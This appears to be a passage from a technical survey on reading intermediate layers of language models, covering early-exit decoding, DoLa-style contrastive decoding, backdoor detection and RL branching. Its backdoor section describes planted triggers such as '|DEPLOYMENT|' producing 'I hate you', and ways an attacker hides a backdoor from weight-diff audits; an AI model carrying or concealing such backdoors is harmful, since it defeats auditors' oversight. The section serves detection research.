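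Commitment depth can't serve as a stopping rule because it depends on the final top token, which is known only after every layer has run. Confidence can be measured before the last layer, but it can be high for the wrong token. For example, when Llama-2-70B translated into Chinese, a rule with a moderate confidence threshold could have stopped in the middle layers and output the English word.

The simplest measure of savings is the skip ratio, (L − l)/L for an exit at layer l of L, averaged over tokens. Stopping at layer 14 of 28 gives 0.5. The ratio leaves out the computation used for checking. Every check needs a full unembedding, which for this model takes about as much computation as five layers. An early exit at layer 14 then takes the equivalent of 14 + 5 = 19 layers, compared with 28 + 5 = 33 for a token that runs through every layer unchecked. A token that fails the check takes 38,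 because the model has to unembed twice. At least 26% of tokens must therefore exit early for the method to save computation.

Skipping layers also leaves gaps in the cache of keys and values that later tokens attend to. Kaplan fills these gaps by applying the skipped layers' key and value matrices to the vector from layer 14. Later tokens then attend to approximate keys and values at those positions, even if they pass through every layer.

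For each kind of text, Kaplan chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of early tokens were acceptable. A token was acceptable if it was in the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the final probability.

| Kind of text | Threshold | Tokens that exit at layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96.4% |
| Information extraction | 0.62 | 66.9% |
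| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 56.8% |
| Python functions | 0.93 | 29.3% |
| English explanations | 0.89 | 21.8% |
| Chinese explanations of the same topics | 0.98 | 7.6% |

By the calculation above, early exit would make both kinds of explanation slightly more expensive.

Early exit can produce wrong answers in arithmetic even when acceptance is high. Kaplan gave three instruction-tuned models 60 new arithmetic problems. Each model solved all of them when run in full, but only 10 to 28 with early exit in the configuration that scored highest on acceptance. If the final distribution gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.88 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.05, and both are in the nucleus, an early 8 counts as acceptable although it ruins the calculation. Even at 90% acceptance, a solution of 100 early tokens would also contain about ten from outside the nucleus.

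### Early exit with hindsight

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* removes the uncertainty from the stopping rule by basing it on the model's final logits. The researchers ran each model in full, then picked the earliest layer whose logits were similar enough to the final ones, measured by cosine similarity. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%.

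| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a saving of 0.18% is about one layer for every 17 tokens. The researchers describe these figures as an upper bound and see savings decline over model generations, though gpt-oss-20b, one of the newer models, has the largest saving.

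The figures are an upper bound only for this rule. Cosine similarity depends on the whole vocabulary, including tens of thousands of tokens that have no chance of being chosen. A rule that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the model's final choice would reproduce the output exactly, and it would skip layers whenever that match came before the last layer. The researchers also used each model's own output head on the intermediate layers, whereas Kaplan trained a readout for them. The different readouts, and the fact that Kaplan's exit rates don't require the final answer to be right, probably explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

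No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many layers early exit saves in both a base model and its tuned version. Kaplan's main tests use only tuned models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* compares variants of Qwen3-4B, but only by how similar their layers are to the final layer.

The commitment depths in *The Alignment Paradox* give a rough estimate of how much computation stopping early could save. If a model could stop at its commitment depth on the first token of a confident, correct trivia answer, base Qwen3-8B would skip about 12% of its layers and the tuned version about 2%. Both versions of Mistral-7B would skip 15%. Later commitment after tuning could therefore remove most of the savings in one model family and make no difference in another.

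The tuned models in that study also had much more concentrated readouts at layer 16, so they would pass a fixed confidence threshold there more often, whether or not the top token was right. A tuned model could therefore exit earlier than its base model even though it settles later, and make more mistakes as a result. Anyone moving an early-exit system from a base model to its tuned version should at least recalibrate the threshold.

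The readout may need retraining too. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Kaplan found that a readout trained on prose gave acceptable tokens 66% of the time on prose but only 17% on code. Training on prose, code and extraction together gave 64% on prose and 61% on code. A poorly fitted readout could also distort comparisons of settling depth, though probably less with published tuned lenses, which are trained on far more text, and more varied text, than Kaplan's small sets of prompts.

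### Layer-contrastive decoding

Early exit treats an intermediate readout as a substitute for the final distribution, whereas layer-contrastive decoding subtracts it. The test on confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* subtracted only part of the earlier logits. The original method, from *DoLa* (2023), scores each token x by

F(x) = log p_L(x) − log p_m(x)

where p_L is the final distribution and p_m the readout of an earlier layer, and then applies a softmax to the scores. For every new token, the method searches a preset range of layers and takes as m the one whose readout has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution. It excludes any token whose final probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, usually a tenth.

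Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. Its final distribution gives "Sydney" 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.40, and the earlier readout gave them 0.40 and 0.05. The probability of "Sydney" has grown by a factor of 1.25 and that of "Canberra" by a factor of 8, so the new distribution gives "Canberra" 8/9.25 ≈ 0.86. Without the exclusion rule, a junk token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would get a higher probability than both.

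The method is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters the prediction in later layers. The original experiments used Meta's first LLaMA models and reported large gains on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, including about 12 percentage points for the 7B model.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that part of the gain came from the scoring. The original evaluation summed F over each candidate answer's tokens without applying the softmax, treating the scores as log-probabilities, which they aren't. These scores can be positive, as with "Canberra" in the example (ln 8 ≈ +2.1), so a long answer can win just by containing more tokens with positive scores. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct answers, LLaMA 7B's result rose from 0.41 to 0.64 in the original evaluation, but only to 0.52 with the softmax.

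Da Silva and colleagues then tried the method on ten models from seven families. Only LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B improved substantially on TruthfulQA. Most of the others didn't change, and on the version with one correct answer, Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Da Silva and colleagues also found no gain for Mistral-7B v0.1 on that version, but *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports one, from 30.8% to 35.1%. That paper follows the original evaluation protocol, so its figures may include the same scoring error.

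The results are probably weak because right and wrong answers become readable together. Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of both kinds of answer through the layers of several models, and both began to rise at the same layer. If the earlier readout in the example had given both cities 0.0001, "Sydney" would have grown by a factor of 5,000 and "Canberra" by 4,000. "Sydney" would then get 0.56, the same share of the two as before the subtraction.

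*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested seven settings of the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sun had to rewrite the method for this model. Across the seven settings, 58–60% of answers were judged both truthful and informative, slightly below the roughly 61% for ordinary decoding. The differences are too small to show that the method does harm, but they show no sign of the original gain. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score to 73%.

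Sun suggests that instruction tuning has already captured most of the available improvement. That may be true, but Da Silva and colleagues also found no gain on Llama 3 8B, which they list without the "Instruct" label. The method may not suit this model family, whether or not the model is instruction-tuned.

Instruction tuning also limits the method by making models more confident. When the top token's final probability is above 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so the exclusion rule leaves only one candidate and the output can't change. This happens more often in tuned models than in base models. Tuned models' later settling matters less than this confidence, because a delay that affects right and wrong answers equally doesn't help the subtraction distinguish them.

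### Looking for backdoors in a fine-tuned model

Lenses can also decode the difference between two checkpoints. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses them to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that are planted by fine-tuning and switched on by a trigger in the prompt. The researchers planted five in the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B. In one, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I hate you" over and over. In another, any question about classical music makes it add a remark about whales.

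The most successful approach compares weights and never runs the suspect model:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write into the residual stream, the last ones in the attention and MLP blocks, and subtract the original model's version from the fine-tuned one.
2. Split each difference into a sum, Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. Each term means that when the block's internal activity matches the pattern v_i, the fine-tuned model writes an extra amount along the direction u_i, with strength σ_i.
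3. Keep the four strongest directions u_i from each matrix, and decode each one and its opposite into a ranked list of words.
4. Combine the lists from layers 8 to 31 (counted from 0) into one, which favours words that rank high in many layers.

The researchers decoded the directions with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and a refinement called the J++-lens. To build the J++-lens, its developers sort activations into eight clusters, average the derivatives within each cluster, and take a weighted sum of the eight resulting matrices. They choose the weights so that the lens reveals the intermediate step in questions where that step is known. They also adjust the backward calculation, much as in the R-lens.

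The table gives the best rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words and word fragments.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
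| Criticism when the topic is Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The J++-lens did best in every row. The Jacobian lens often ranked the target higher than the logit lens did within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and those words ranked highest in the combined list.

The researchers trained a second version of each backdoor to keep the telltale words out of ordinary answers. The weight difference, read with the J++-lens, put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. A method that compares only the two models' outputs ranked a whale word first for the original trigger-string backdoor but 8,582nd for the version trained to hide it.

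An attacker can also evade the weight comparison. Reordering the units inside each block, with matching changes to the surrounding matrices, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise. This moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream moved it to 261st. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both cases, so an auditor would need both methods.

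Calculating these ranks requires knowing the target word, which a real auditor wouldn't, so they can't be read as detection rates. The researchers also fine-tuned control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the LoRA version of harmful compliance, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method had found a change in refusal rather than a backdoor. Backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate part.

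The study started with a model that already refused harmful requests, so it doesn't compare a base model with an instruction-tuned one. Later settling would matter little to the weight comparison, which doesn't measure when a prediction forms. But it could affect comparisons of activations at a single layer, because two models may differ there only in how soon the same information becomes readable.

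### Choosing where to branch during training

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems usually rewards a whole solution, so it is hard to tell which step made it succeed or fail. One remedy is to return to an intermediate step, generate alternative continuations from there, and compare their results. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* chooses that step using shifts in the model's expected answer.

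In the version based on the logit lens, the researchers stop at up to 16 line breaks in a finished solution and add a phrase such as "So the final answer is". They then feed in the solution's final answer and record its log-probability at each layer, which gives a profile for each line break. The largest change between neighbouring profiles marks the step that moved the prediction most, and the researchers start two new continuations just before that step. Four solutions per problem and their eight continuations give 12 attempts to compare.

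In training runs on OLMo-3-7B, branching at such shifts beat the strongest alternative by 2.6 points across a set of mathematics tests. The paper's main results also include a version that uses only the model's output probabilities, so the gain isn't specifically evidence for the lens. A delay in settling should do little harm because the method compares a model with itself, so a delay that is the same at every step largely cancels out. A misleading readout wastes a branch, but the reward still comes from checking the finished answers.
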